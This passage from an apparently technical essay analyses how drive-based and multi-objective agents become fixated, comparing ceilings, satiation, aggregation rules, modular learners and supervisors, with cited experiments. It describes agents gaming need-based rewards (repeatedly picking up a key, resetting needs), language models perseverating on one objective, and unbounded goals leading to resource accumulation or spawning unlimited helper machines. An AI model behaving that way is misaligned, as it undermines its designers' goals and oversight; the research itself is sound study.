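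These errors resemble perseveration, but they are much milder than the threats to the supplier, and the businesses survived them. The errors provide little evidence about whether a 2026 model would pass the BioBlue tasks, because a shop owner nearly always benefits from more profit, whereas a regulated variable can be too high.

### Drive or repeated pattern

A drive comes from a deficit and fades as the deficit shrinks. In that sense, GPT-4o mini showed something like a drive for A, the variable it kept under control in its run. It fed A when A was low and usually stopped when A was no longer low. But it fed B regardless of need, giving it 325 units when B was already more than 10,000 above its target.

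Someone could reply that the model had replaced its original goal with a new one, to raise B as far as possible. Such a goal involves no deficit and can never be satisfied, but it could still control behaviour as a drive does. It would also explain why the model returned to B each time it had dealt with A.

However, the model kept pursuing B after B had lost its value, which is the usual sign of a habit. More of B had negative value, and the model received that information at every step.

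Lee and colleagues compared the internal activity behind unusually high and unusually low bets in two open models. Adding the difference to a model's activity made it bet a larger share of its money, and removing it made the model bet less. Adding a different pattern, which also predicted bets, had no effect. So the models contain a state that helps to set the size of a bet, as any system that chooses a number must. To count as a drive, the state would also have to rise with a need and fall once the need was met, which the experiment did not test.

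*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines how a model keeps to a goal while it writes code. The researchers propose that the model repeatedly works out the goal from the task description, rather than carrying it forward from word to word, and compares it with the progress so far to choose what to do next. When they changed what the model could read from the description halfway through, it switched to a different part of the task.

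This does not necessarily rule out drives. The grooming robot also recalculates its motivations from scratch for every choice, and its drives last because its deficits do. In a language model, the text lasts, including the record of the model's own actions. A pattern in that record could therefore keep one behaviour going without any lasting internal pressure.

*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) lists experiments that could help separate the two accounts. One is to delete the history and show the model only the current state, which is all it needs to choose well in these tasks. Others are to remove single steps from the history, insert a runaway sequence into a healthy run, or ask the model what its main objective is now.

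If the runaway stopped as soon as the history was gone, that would favour copying, but not conclusively, because a goal the model had picked up from the text would disappear with the text. Continued overfeeding would also be ambiguous because, as Pihlakas points out, a model could infer from an extreme value that it is meant to push the variable further.

A better test would keep the history and change which action affects which variable. Suppose the model has just replied with 0 for A and 325 for B, and the experimenter announces that from now on the first number feeds B and the second feeds A. A model pursuing B should move the large number to the first position, while one continuing a pattern should leave it in the second, sending A far above its target. The experimenter would also have to make this switch in healthy runs to check that the model can follow the new instruction.

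## Limiting how strong a drive can become

Time limits and emergency interrupts act on a drive that already has control. A designer can also intervene earlier by limiting each drive's strength before the agent compares the drives. The grooming robot is convenient for testing such limits because its formula gives the exact strength of every motivation.

### Ceilings on drives and cues

The simplest limit is a maximum value. A maximum on cues protects against superstimuli. If a post has a cue of 1,000 and the robot treats it as 100, the normal maximum, the coat deficit has to reach 167 instead of 20 before it outweighs any level of hunger. The maximum doesn't help a robot with a false target, or one at a broken post that looks normal, because the cue there is already within the limit.

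A ceiling on the motivation covers those cases too, and the designer doesn't need to know why the motivation was too strong. Suppose the motivation to groom can never exceed 700. Hunger then takes over once energy drops below 300, even with the false coat target of 1,200, which leaves the agent about 30 seconds to find food.

Until energy reaches 300, however, the robot keeps rubbing a perfect coat. The ceiling protects the neglected need but does nothing about useless action.

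The ceilings also have to differ between drives. If every motivation stopped at 700, hunger and grooming would tie once energy fell below 300, just when the robot most needed to rank them. Taking the logarithm of every motivation would avoid ties, but it would not change what a winner-take-all agent does, because the largest motivation still has the largest logarithm.

The designer therefore has to decide in advance which needs can outrank which, and a drive without a ceiling can still cause fixation. If the energy sensor got stuck at zero, hunger would always be at least 1,000. Grooming is capped at 700, so the robot would never groom again. Without the cap on grooming, it would still groom when it came across a post with no food in view.

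### Satiation and habituation

The robot's drive to groom already satiates, but a broken post or a false target prevents this. A designer can add a second form of satiation that depends on the number of strokes. Each stroke should add 20 units, so 50 strokes should restore even a completely neglected side. If the drive drops to zero after 50 strokes and recovers slowly, the robot will leave even when the post is broken or the target is false. But if the post is worn and each stroke adds only 10 units, the robot will leave a completely neglected side half restored.

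Ordinary satiation removes the reason to continue without penalising excess. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that for biological needs, too much is as harmful as too little. (Homeostasis is the process of keeping internal variables within a healthy range.) The essay suggests a reward that penalises deviations in both directions:

reward = −(sum over all needs of weight × (target − actual)²)

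With a weight of 1, the penalty is 100 points for a variable 10 units above its target and 400 points for one 20 units above. This discourages an agent from overshooting, but if the target is too high, the same penalty makes the agent keep raising the variable.

*Habituation* can weaken a response even when the need remains. Suppose the effect of a post's cue shrinks by 5 per cent for every second the robot stays there. A robot with the false target of 1,200 arrives with a perfect coat and 800 units of energy. Its motivation to groom starts at 1,200 and falls to about 450 after 27 seconds. By then its energy deficit has grown to 470, so it leaves with 530 units of energy.

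Habituation of this kind does not weaken a drive when a large deficit can sustain it without a cue, as when the robot's coat is ruined and the arena has no posts. The habituation also has to wear off while the robot is away from the posts, or the robot would eventually ignore posts that work. The useless grooming can therefore return in bouts. If food cues weakened in the same way, a hungry robot would lose some of the persistence that keeps it eating until it is nearly full.

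Habituation can act on rewards as well as cues. For example, Prasad's bonus for checking halved repeatedly, which limited the total an agent could earn by going back and forth.

### Checking that a target can be reached

A designer who knows that the coat can't exceed 1,000 can reject a target of 1,200 before the robot starts. In the stress model the target changes, so the check has to be repeated while the robot runs.

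An agent that doesn't know the maximum could estimate it. If 20 strokes in a row leave the coat at 1,000, the agent could lower its target to 1,000, and the false deficit would disappear. But 20 strokes at a broken post would also leave the coat unchanged, so an agent with its coat at 400 would lower its target to 400 and ignore the next post it found, even if that one worked.

Under a safer rule, the agent keeps the target but suspends the drive, retrying occasionally. If it waits one minute before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, it retries ten times in the first day. The drawback is that it notices improvements late. After eight hours of retrying, it could take roughly another eight to discover that someone has mended the post.

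An agent can reach some targets only by neglecting everything else. In an essay, Pihlakas calls such an objective a "negative utility monster", because it is always furthest from being satisfied and so takes up all the agent's attention. Pihlakas concludes that the agent needs some form of triage, but leaves open how it should decide what to abandon. Checking only whether a target is possible would not catch this problem.

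### Dividing ten units between two drives

Some agents add up the benefits of each option across all their drives and choose the highest total. How they combine the benefits then determines how well they balance their needs. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between drives A and B, giving a units to A and b to B. The drives have weights wA and wB. Three common rules are to maximise

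- a linear sum: wA × a + wB × b
- a logarithmic sum: wA × ln a + wB × ln b
- the worst-off need: the smaller of wA × a and wB × b

Under the linear sum, each unit given to A adds wA and each unit given to B adds wB, regardless of how many units each drive has already received. The drive with the larger weight therefore gets all ten units, even if the weights are 1.01 and 1.

The logarithmic sum has diminishing returns. Extra effort for A adds value at a rate of wA/a, which shrinks as a grows. The best division makes wA/a equal to wB/b, so the drives share the effort in proportion to their weights. Under the worst-off rule, the agent gives effort to whichever drive has the smaller weighted amount until the two amounts are equal, so the drive with the lower weight gets the larger share.

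The table adds two other curves, one gentler than the logarithm and one stronger:

| Rule | A and B with weights 2:1 | A and B with weights 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Sum of weight × square root of amount | 8 and 2 | 9.999 and 0.001 |
| Sum of weight × logarithm of amount | 6.67 and 3.33 | 9.90 and 0.10 |
| Sum of −weight ÷ amount | 5.86 and 4.14 | 9.09 and 0.91 |
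| Smaller weighted amount | 3.33 and 6.67 | 0.10 and 9.90 |

If the two needs matter equally and the 100:1 ratio is a mistake, each drive should get five units. The logarithm gives B 0.10 units, which is more than nothing but too little if B needs one unit to keep the agent alive. Curvature therefore reduces the effect of mis-scaling but does not remove it. The worst-off rule errs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

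The effect of a wrong weight also depends on whether it is applied before or after the curve. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, apply it before, scoring a gain of x as ln(1 + cx), where c is the weight. If c is 100 for A and 1 for B, the best division of ten units is 5.50 for A and 4.50 for B, which almost cancels the mistake. But if c is 1 for A and 0.01 for B, A gets all ten units, although the ratio is the same. The curve is nearly straight for small numbers, so it compresses an inflated drive but does little to correct one whose scale is too small.

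A linear sum has another weakness, which no choice of weights can fix. Suppose an agent can get ten units of food, ten units of water, or four of each, because visiting both places takes time. If the weights add up to 1, the mixed option always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. The agent will never choose the mixture, even if it needs both food and water to survive. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, use the general form of this point to argue that agents should keep separate rewards for separate objectives. They are replying to Silver and colleagues, who hold that maximising a single number is enough for intelligence.

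The argument is strong against linear weighting but weaker against single numbers in general. A logarithmic sum is also a single number, and maximising it with equal weights would give four units of each. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can fully represent a strict order of priority, in which no amount of one objective makes up for the smallest loss in another.

### When the worst-off need takes everything

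The worst-off rule is appealing because a very large amount of food can't compensate for a lack of water. But it directs effort to the need in the worst state even when little can be done for it. Suppose A and B have equal weights, but a unit of effort spent on B achieves only a thousandth as much as a unit spent on A. To keep the two equal, an agent with 10 units has to give B 9.99 and A 0.01. The linear sum would give everything to A. The logarithmic sum would still split the effort evenly, because its split doesn't depend on how effective each unit is.

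If effort on B achieves nothing, B stays at zero whatever the agent does, and all the options tie under the worst-off rule. An agent that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst need would then give all ten units to A. But an agent that expects even a slight improvement in B will keep working on it, so the rule needs a reliable target check.

The same rule can stop an agent with many objectives from doing anything, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of slightly harming each of 20 independent objectives, it will leave all of them unharmed only about 12 per cent of the time, so doing nothing usually scores better. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent could then ask a person for help.

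A *soft minimum* is a compromise between the average and the worst case. *RVPO* (2026) describes one for training an agent on several rewards at once. The method compares a group of attempts and converts each reward into Z, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the group's average for that objective. It then scores each attempt as

score = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−kZ) across the objectives)

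The constant k sets how much the worst objective counts. As k approaches zero, the score approaches the average of the Z values, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest of them. For example, one attempt might have Z values of 2 and −1, and another might have 0 on both. The uneven attempt has the higher average, 0.5 against 0, but the balanced one scores higher once k exceeds about 0.48. The uneven attempt scores −0.36 at k = 1 and −0.93 at k = 10.

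Using standard deviations removes errors caused by units, so multiplying every reward for one objective by a hundred leaves its Z values unchanged. But converting rewards this way can also exaggerate trivial differences. If effort barely affects one need, the attempts will differ only slightly on it, and the conversion will stretch those differences to the same spread as any other objective's. That need can then have as much influence as a vital one.

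*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also defines a soft minimum and gives a practical reason to prefer smooth rules. Its learning method works for any objective that is continuous and differentiable, but a strict minimum is not differentiable at points where one need replaces another as the worst off.

### What the experiments show

Smith and colleagues tested several curves on small grid worlds in which an agent had to complete a task without causing damage. In one world, it delivered bottles and might drop and break them on the way. In another, it could take a shortcut through doors but lost points for leaving one open. The agent received a reward for the task and a separate penalty for side effects.

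They tested the effect of mis-scaling by multiplying one of the two by a constant and leaving the other alone. The table gives average scores over 5,000 rounds of learning for three rules. The first uses the logarithm for gains, and the second replaces it with 1 − e^(−x), which levels off at 1. Both apply a penalty to losses that grows exponentially. The third brings side effects within a set threshold before it pursues the task.

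| Change | Task | Logarithm | Levels off at 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottles | 5.57 | 4.61 | 2.55 |
| None | Doors | 4.31 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Task reward × 100 | Bottles | 5.38 | −16.27 | 2.04 |
| Task reward × 100 | Doors | 4.94 | −27.93 | 4.01 |
| Penalty × 0.01 | Bottles | 0.03 | 6.37 | 1.67 |
| Penalty × 0.01 | Doors | −0.93 | 5.36 | −0.79 |

The logarithmic rule still worked when the task reward was made a hundred times larger, but did badly when the penalty was made a hundred times smaller, even though both changes increase the reward relative to the penalty by the same factor. We would expect this difference from the allocation example.

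The rule that levels off did the reverse. It differs from the logarithmic rule only in how it treats gains, so that difference must cause its collapse. A gain of 5 already scores 0.99, close to the ceiling, so once all gains are a hundred times larger, a learning agent can hardly tell a good result from an excellent one.

The evidence has limits. All the rules performed about equally well by the end of learning, so they differed mainly in how many mistakes the agents made along the way. The score combines task performance and side effects using weights that Smith and colleagues describe as arbitrary. In a third task, where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the scores of most rules swung between about 11 and −15 as the scales changed.

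A reward with the right shape does not guarantee that an agent will learn to keep its needs in balance. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built a set of grid worlds that penalise both too little and too much food or drink. The agents included DQN, a standard learning algorithm, in three versions that each had about a million training steps. The map changed between rounds:

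| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.86 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within a range | −181.76 | −184.37 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

DQN and the language model were almost perfect at collecting food, but no better than random at keeping it within a range. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. When the map never changed, the best DQN version improved only to −72.91 with one need and −169.57 with two.

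This is a failure of regulation, but not necessarily fixation. The agents failed even with a single need, so competition between needs can't be the whole explanation. The total score also doesn't show whether they ate too much or too little, and GPT-4o mini had only one test run per task. Averages can hide rare failures too. Pihlakas saw DQN agents do well in 95 per cent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 per cent.

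The language models in BioBlue gave nearly everything to one objective even though the rewards were logarithmic. The models only read about these rewards in their prompts. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesise that using such reward curves during training would make balancing the objectives the best strategy, but the DQN results are a reason for caution.

### Bounded drives that never finish

Designers limit drives partly because unlimited goals can be dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and suggested that it might learn to quarry stone, use vehicles and even set up a company. They presented this as a route to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues, however, consider it inherently dangerous for an agent to pursue one goal without limit, and mention *satisficing*, or aiming for a result that is good enough, as a safer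 alternative.

Giving the agent a target of 100 pebbles may not solve the problem, because the agent can never be completely sure that it has 100, or that it will still have them tomorrow. It could keep counting them, guard them, or collect spares. Pihlakas's essay raises similar problems, including an AI that uses all available resources to confirm that it is safe, and agents that accumulate money or guarantees against future risks.

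One reply is that checking has diminishing returns too. Suppose the agent's doubt starts at 1,000 points and each count halves it. If each count takes one point of effort, the agent stops after nine, because the tenth would reduce the doubt by slightly less than a point. Even if each count took a thousandth of that effort, the agent would stop after 19.

This depends on how quickly the doubt shrinks. If it falls to a half after one count, a third after two and a quarter after three, the agent makes 31 counts when the effort penalty is one point per count, and 999 when it is a thousandth of a point. With no penalty, the agent never stops under either pattern, so diminishing returns limit the checking only if effort is penalised.

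Pihlakas's essay replies that an agent with several needs will turn to another one when further effort on the first brings little benefit. This works as long as another need is pressing, but an agent whose other needs are all met has no reason to do something else instead of counting again. It could also build a second machine to do the counting while it attends to its other needs, and that machine might have no limits of its own. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the agent treat the machine's resource use and side effects as its own.

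A more reliable remedy is to set a tolerance below which the agent treats doubt as zero. If the agent treats 99 per cent certainty as complete, the halving pattern ends after seven counts, however much or little effort each one takes. However, the agent will sometimes stop when a pebble is missing.

Stockpiles are harder to limit, because a need that is bounded at each moment can be unlimited over time. The grooming robot can hold only 1,000 units of energy, but it uses about ten a second, so a day's supply would be 864,000 units. Discounting the future reduces the value of a large store. If each day's supply is worth 10 per cent less than the previous day's, even an endless store is worth only ten times the first day's supply. But each further day's supply still adds some value, so an agent that can store food without giving anything up has no reason to stop storing it.

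The designer can give the store its own target, with a penalty for exceeding it. The agent will then stop collecting at, say, three days' supply, and will starve if a shortage lasts longer than that.

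## Giving each drive its own learner or adding a supervisor

Ceilings and curves limit how strongly a drive can compete, but one system still weighs every need. A designer can instead give each need its own learner, so that no single estimate of value covers them all. Another approach leaves the drives unchanged and adds a supervisor that intervenes when one has been in control for too long.

### One learner or several

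Many learning agents store a value for each available action and choose by comparing these *action values*. An agent rewarded for reducing its overall drive usually has one learner and one set of action values. In a *modular* agent, each need has a separate learner, or module, whose reward depends only on that need. Each module assigns a value to every available action, and the agent combines the modules' values each time it acts.

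*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a grid world with four resources, one centred on each corner. The agent could see the three-by-three block of cells around it and the levels of its four regulated variables. At each step it moved one cell, and each variable rose by the amount of its resource in the new cell and fell by 0.004. The resources never ran out. All four variables started at 0.5 with a target of 5, and each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps to learn.

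The single learner was a DQN rewarded for reducing the overall drive, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller DQNs, which together had as many adjustable parameters as the single one (about 1.09 million) and received the same information. It added the modules' values for each move and took the move with the highest total. Dulberg and colleagues compared the designs in three ways:

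- **Exploration.** Agents began by moving at random and gradually cut random moves to one in a hundred. The researchers varied the length of this phase from one step to 10,000. The single learner improved with more exploration. The modular agent did about equally well throughout, and with a one-step phase it matched or beat the best single learners.
- **Time to stability.** With a 5,000-step phase and 50 agents of each type, the modular agents settled at their targets first. The single learners overshot and took longer.
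- **Recovery after a change.** At step 15,000, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level no agent had met before and none could alter. The modular agents kept the other three variables stable. In the single learners those variables were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module learns from exploration driven by the others. When the agent goes to get food, for example, the water module learns about places it would not have chosen. The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a wider range of environments and adds that modular agents cope better as the number of needs grows.

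The recovery test is the most relevant to fixation, because the stuck variable is a need that nothing can meet. The drive formula may explain much of the result. A variable stuck 15 units from its target adds 15⁴ to the sum inside the overall drive. When a second variable is one unit short of its target, this extra term cuts the single learner's reward per unit of relief from 2 to about 0.009. The matching module in the other agent still earns 2, because its reward doesn't depend on the stuck variable. With m = 1 the stuck variable would not reduce the single learner's reward, and a single learner might recover much better, but Dulberg and colleagues tested only one pair of exponents.

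The stuck variable's module also earned no reward whatever the agent did, so it had no lasting basis for ranking one move above another. A module that still predicted a large reward would have been a harder test.

The grid task was also easy in other ways. A variable took 1,250 steps to fall from its target to zero and the walk between neighbouring corners took about ten, so a long visit to one resource did little harm to the other needs. All four variables had the same scale, starting level and target, so the experiment did not test what happens when one module's values are too large.

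### Adding up the values

Suppose the grooming robot had an energy module and a coat module, and could see both food and a post. The table gives invented values for its two options, first with the modules on the same scale and then with the coat module's values multiplied by ten:

| | Eat | Groom | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy module | 8 | 2 | |
| Coat module | 1 | 3 | |
| Sum | 9 | 5 | Eat |
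| Coat module × 10 | 10 | 30 | |
| New sum | 18 | 32 | Groom |

Neither module's preference has changed. The energy module loses 6 if the robot grooms and the coat module loses 2 if it eats, so multiplying the coat module's values by any factor above 3 reverses the choice. A single learner whose reward was a plain sum would make the same mistake if the coat's share of that reward were ten times too large, so splitting the learner into modules does not correct the error in scale.

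A wrong choice of units or a false target could produce such a factor. If a module's drive is the square of its deficit, as in Dulberg's modules, a stroke that raises the coat from 980 to 1,000 earns a reward of 20² = 400 with the true target of 1,000. With a false target of 1,200, the same stroke earns 220² − 200² = 8,400, or 21 times as much.

Adding the modules' values can also make an agent stall. In Q-learning, which DQN is based on, each module values an action as if it would choose all the later actions itself. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two goals, where reaching either one ends the run. If each goal is worth 1 and a one-step delay multiplies a reward by γ, waiting for a step is worth γ to each module, because each assumes that the agent will then go to its goal. The total for waiting is 2γ and the total for either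 goal is 1, so the agent waits forever if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it moves only if one goal is worth more than nine times the other.

Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a maze game with a separate module for each possible fruit position. With γ at 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, it played almost perfectly, but a low γ gives distant rewards almost no weight. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5 because it worked best for their single learner. That value is also the limit in the two-goal example, so their modular agents might have done worse with a higher one.

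In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) offer a remedy that doesn't require a low γ. The agent still adds up the modules' values, but each module learns by Sarsa, which values an action according to what the whole agent actually does next. Each module's values then no longer assume that it will control the agent's later actions, and the agent learns the best policy for the sum of the modules' rewards.

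That guarantee does not protect against a mis-scaled module. If the coat module's rewards are ten times too large, Q-decomposition finds the best policy for a robot whose coat matters ten times as much as it should.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid. One module earned rewards for finding food and the other for avoiding a wolf. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit's score settled at a clearly lower level. They explain that an agent that adds the modules' values will then favour avoiding the wolf and almost ignore food.

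### Normalising the modules

The natural remedy is to put the modules on a common scale before combining them, for example by dividing each module's values by the gap between its best and worst action at that moment. In the table, this divides the energy module's values by 6 and the coat module's by 2, or by 20 after the inflation. This removes the factor of ten but, as with standard deviations, makes trivial differences count as much as vital ones. The two modules therefore always tie, even when the robot is starving and its coat is only slightly untidy.

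Dividing each module's values by their long-run average keeps short-term differences in urgency. If the coat module's values have always been ten times too large, so is their average, and the division cancels the error. But the division also cancels the effect of a long emergency. If food becomes scarce and the energy module's values stay ten times higher than usual for long enough, their average rises tenfold too, and hunger gets no more weight than it did before the shortage.

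A designer could prevent this by measuring the average once, under normal conditions, and holding it constant. The agent would then have no defence against a target that drifts later, as the coat target did in the stress experiments.

Modules can also get out of balance when their number changes. Laroche and colleagues describe agents in the maze game that could not reliably collect the last fruits, because the influence of the ghosts, even distant ones, outweighed that of the few fruit modules with reward left to collect. An earlier system for Ms. Pac-Man corrected for this by adjusting the scale according to how many fruits were left.

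No rule for combining modules can have every property a designer might want. Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof by Bhat and colleagues, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more actions, a rule can't do all of the following:

- work for any set of modules;
- choose an action that every module prefers;
- compare two actions without being influenced by a third;
- ignore the scale of each module's values;
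- prevent any one module from always getting its way.

Ignoring scale is a questionable aim for a drive-based agent, because a large value may be an error, but it may also mean that the agent is about to run out of energy.

### Bidding by expected loss

An agent can follow the module that would lose most if ignored, instead of adding values. Humphrys introduced this method in *W-learning* (1995). Each module learns from experience how much worse it does when another module controls the agent, and bids that amount for control.

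Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which module A values two actions at 1.1 and 1, while module B values them at 0 and 0.9. If the highest value wins, the agent takes the first action and B gets nothing. Under W-learning, A bids only 0.1, the amount it would lose if the agent took the second action, and B wins with a bid of 0.9. A still gets 1, so a small loss for one module produces a large gain for the other.

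Humphrys compared several designs in a simulated house robot that had to vacuum, recharge, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and put out fires:

| Design | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner with a combined reward | 6.3 |
| Hand-written list of priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, where each module sees only what concerns it | 13.4 |
| Separate modules with a learned switch | 13.6 |
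| W-learning, where each module bids on the full situation | 14.9 |
| Module with the highest value wins | 15.3 |
| Modules calculate their losses directly and bid those | 18.2 |

Every modular design scored at least twice as much as the single learner. But Humphrys used an evolutionary search to find the reward sizes that gave the best overall score for all the versions in which modules compete by value or loss. In the winning version, the reward for identifying a person was 1 and the reward for reaching the charger was 0.01. The scores therefore show how well these methods work when reward sizes are carefully tuned. Humphrys notes that a module with larger rewards makes higher bids and wins control in more situations.

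With two modules and two actions, bidding by loss always gives the same result as adding the values. In the earlier table, the energy module bids 6 and the coat module bids 2. After the inflation, the coat module bids 20, so the robot grooms.

The methods differ when there are more modules. Suppose a starving robot's energy module will lose 10 unless the robot eats, while four other modules will lose 3 each if it does. Adding the values favours the four, whose losses total 12. Under W-learning, the energy module wins by 10 to 3. Humphrys expected that in agents that add values, the majority would overrule a need that can never recover if ignored now, but did not test such agents. W-learning protects the critical need from a majority of correctly scaled modules, but if one of the four had values four times too large, it would bid 12 and win.

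### A supervisor

A supervisor does not compete for control. It watches the whole agent over a longer period and changes which drive is in charge if something looks wrong. For the grooming robot, it could apply three rules:

1. **Time share:** act if a drive takes much more time, or much less, than it does in a healthy robot.
2. **Neglect:** act if a variable falls below 300 while the robot is busy with another need.
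3. **Progress:** act if the variable that the robot is working on has not improved for ten seconds.

The supervisor would then block the current drive for perhaps half a minute and give control to the most neglected need. The main difference from a time limit or an emergency interrupt is that the supervisor compares all the drives before it acts. It has the same drawbacks as they do, and blocking a behaviour can strengthen the drive behind it, as happened in the stressed robot.

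In Simpkins and Isbell's system, Arbi-Q, a supervisor called the *arbitrator* learns from its own reward which module to obey in each situation. It never uses the modules' values, so their scale cannot affect its choice. The rabbit performed as well with the inflated wolf module as with the original one.

This solves the scaling problem by moving the judgement of what matters into the arbitrator's reward, which the designer has to get right. In the experiment, that reward was the same score the researchers used to measure success. A poorly chosen reward could produce fixation even if every module worked perfectly. Arbi-Q also can't compromise, because each action it selects is some module's first choice. If the best action is every module's second choice, the agent will never deliberately take it.

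### When the supervisor shares the fault

A supervisor that gets its information from the drives will repeat their mistakes. Suppose the robot has been at a post for some time and its true energy is down to 300:

| Fault | What a supervisor using the same data concludes | Evidence that would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Coat target of 1,200 | The coat is still 200 short, so grooming is justified | The coat's known maximum of 1,000 |
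| Coat sensor stuck at 0 | The coat is the most neglected need | A second coat sensor |
| Energy sensor stuck at 1,000 | The robot does not need food | Time since the last meal |

The progress rule would detect the first two faults, because the coat reading never changes. But with the stuck coat sensor, the neglect rule would then send the robot back to the post. The designer has to decide which rule takes priority, and a coat that really is at zero beside a broken post produces the same readings as the stuck sensor.

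The stuck energy sensor is the most dangerous of the three, because neither rule that reads the robot's variables would respond. The time-share rule could still help because it uses a record of behaviour. After a minute without food, the robot must have used about 600 units of energy, whatever the sensor reads. The supervisor would also have to decide when to end the meal, because the sensor would already read full when the robot started eating.

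Extra sensors help only if they fail independently. When two energy sensors disagree, the supervisor can detect that one is wrong but not which. Using the lower reading prevents starvation, but then a sensor stuck at zero keeps the robot feeding forever. With three sensors, the supervisor can use the middle reading, which is safe as long as only one of them fails.

No tests of a supervisor for an agent with several needs appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used a single learner, but it shows what information a supervisor would have. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Its three needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need grew over time on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent earned a reward for reducing it.

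When the needs grew fastest, nine of ten agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This kept the need to pick things up between 0.10 and 0.33 on average, while the other two needs stayed at 0.90 or higher. This behaviour lost them reward overall. A supervisor could easily detect such one-sided behaviour from the needs alone.

A supervisor might also step in too early. In a second environment, agents repeatedly picked up the key for a while, but nearly all of them stopped on their own. Moving a fixated agent might not cure it either. Metoyer started some agents close to the goal early in training, and 10 of 20 still developed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

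Metoyer then gave agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. Their behaviour stayed close to random and they did not reset constantly, but their needs remained very low throughout. A supervisor that monitored only those needs would have missed the problem, but it could have detected it quickly by counting completed tasks, because these agents usually used nearly all of their 640 steps, while successful agents finished in about 20.
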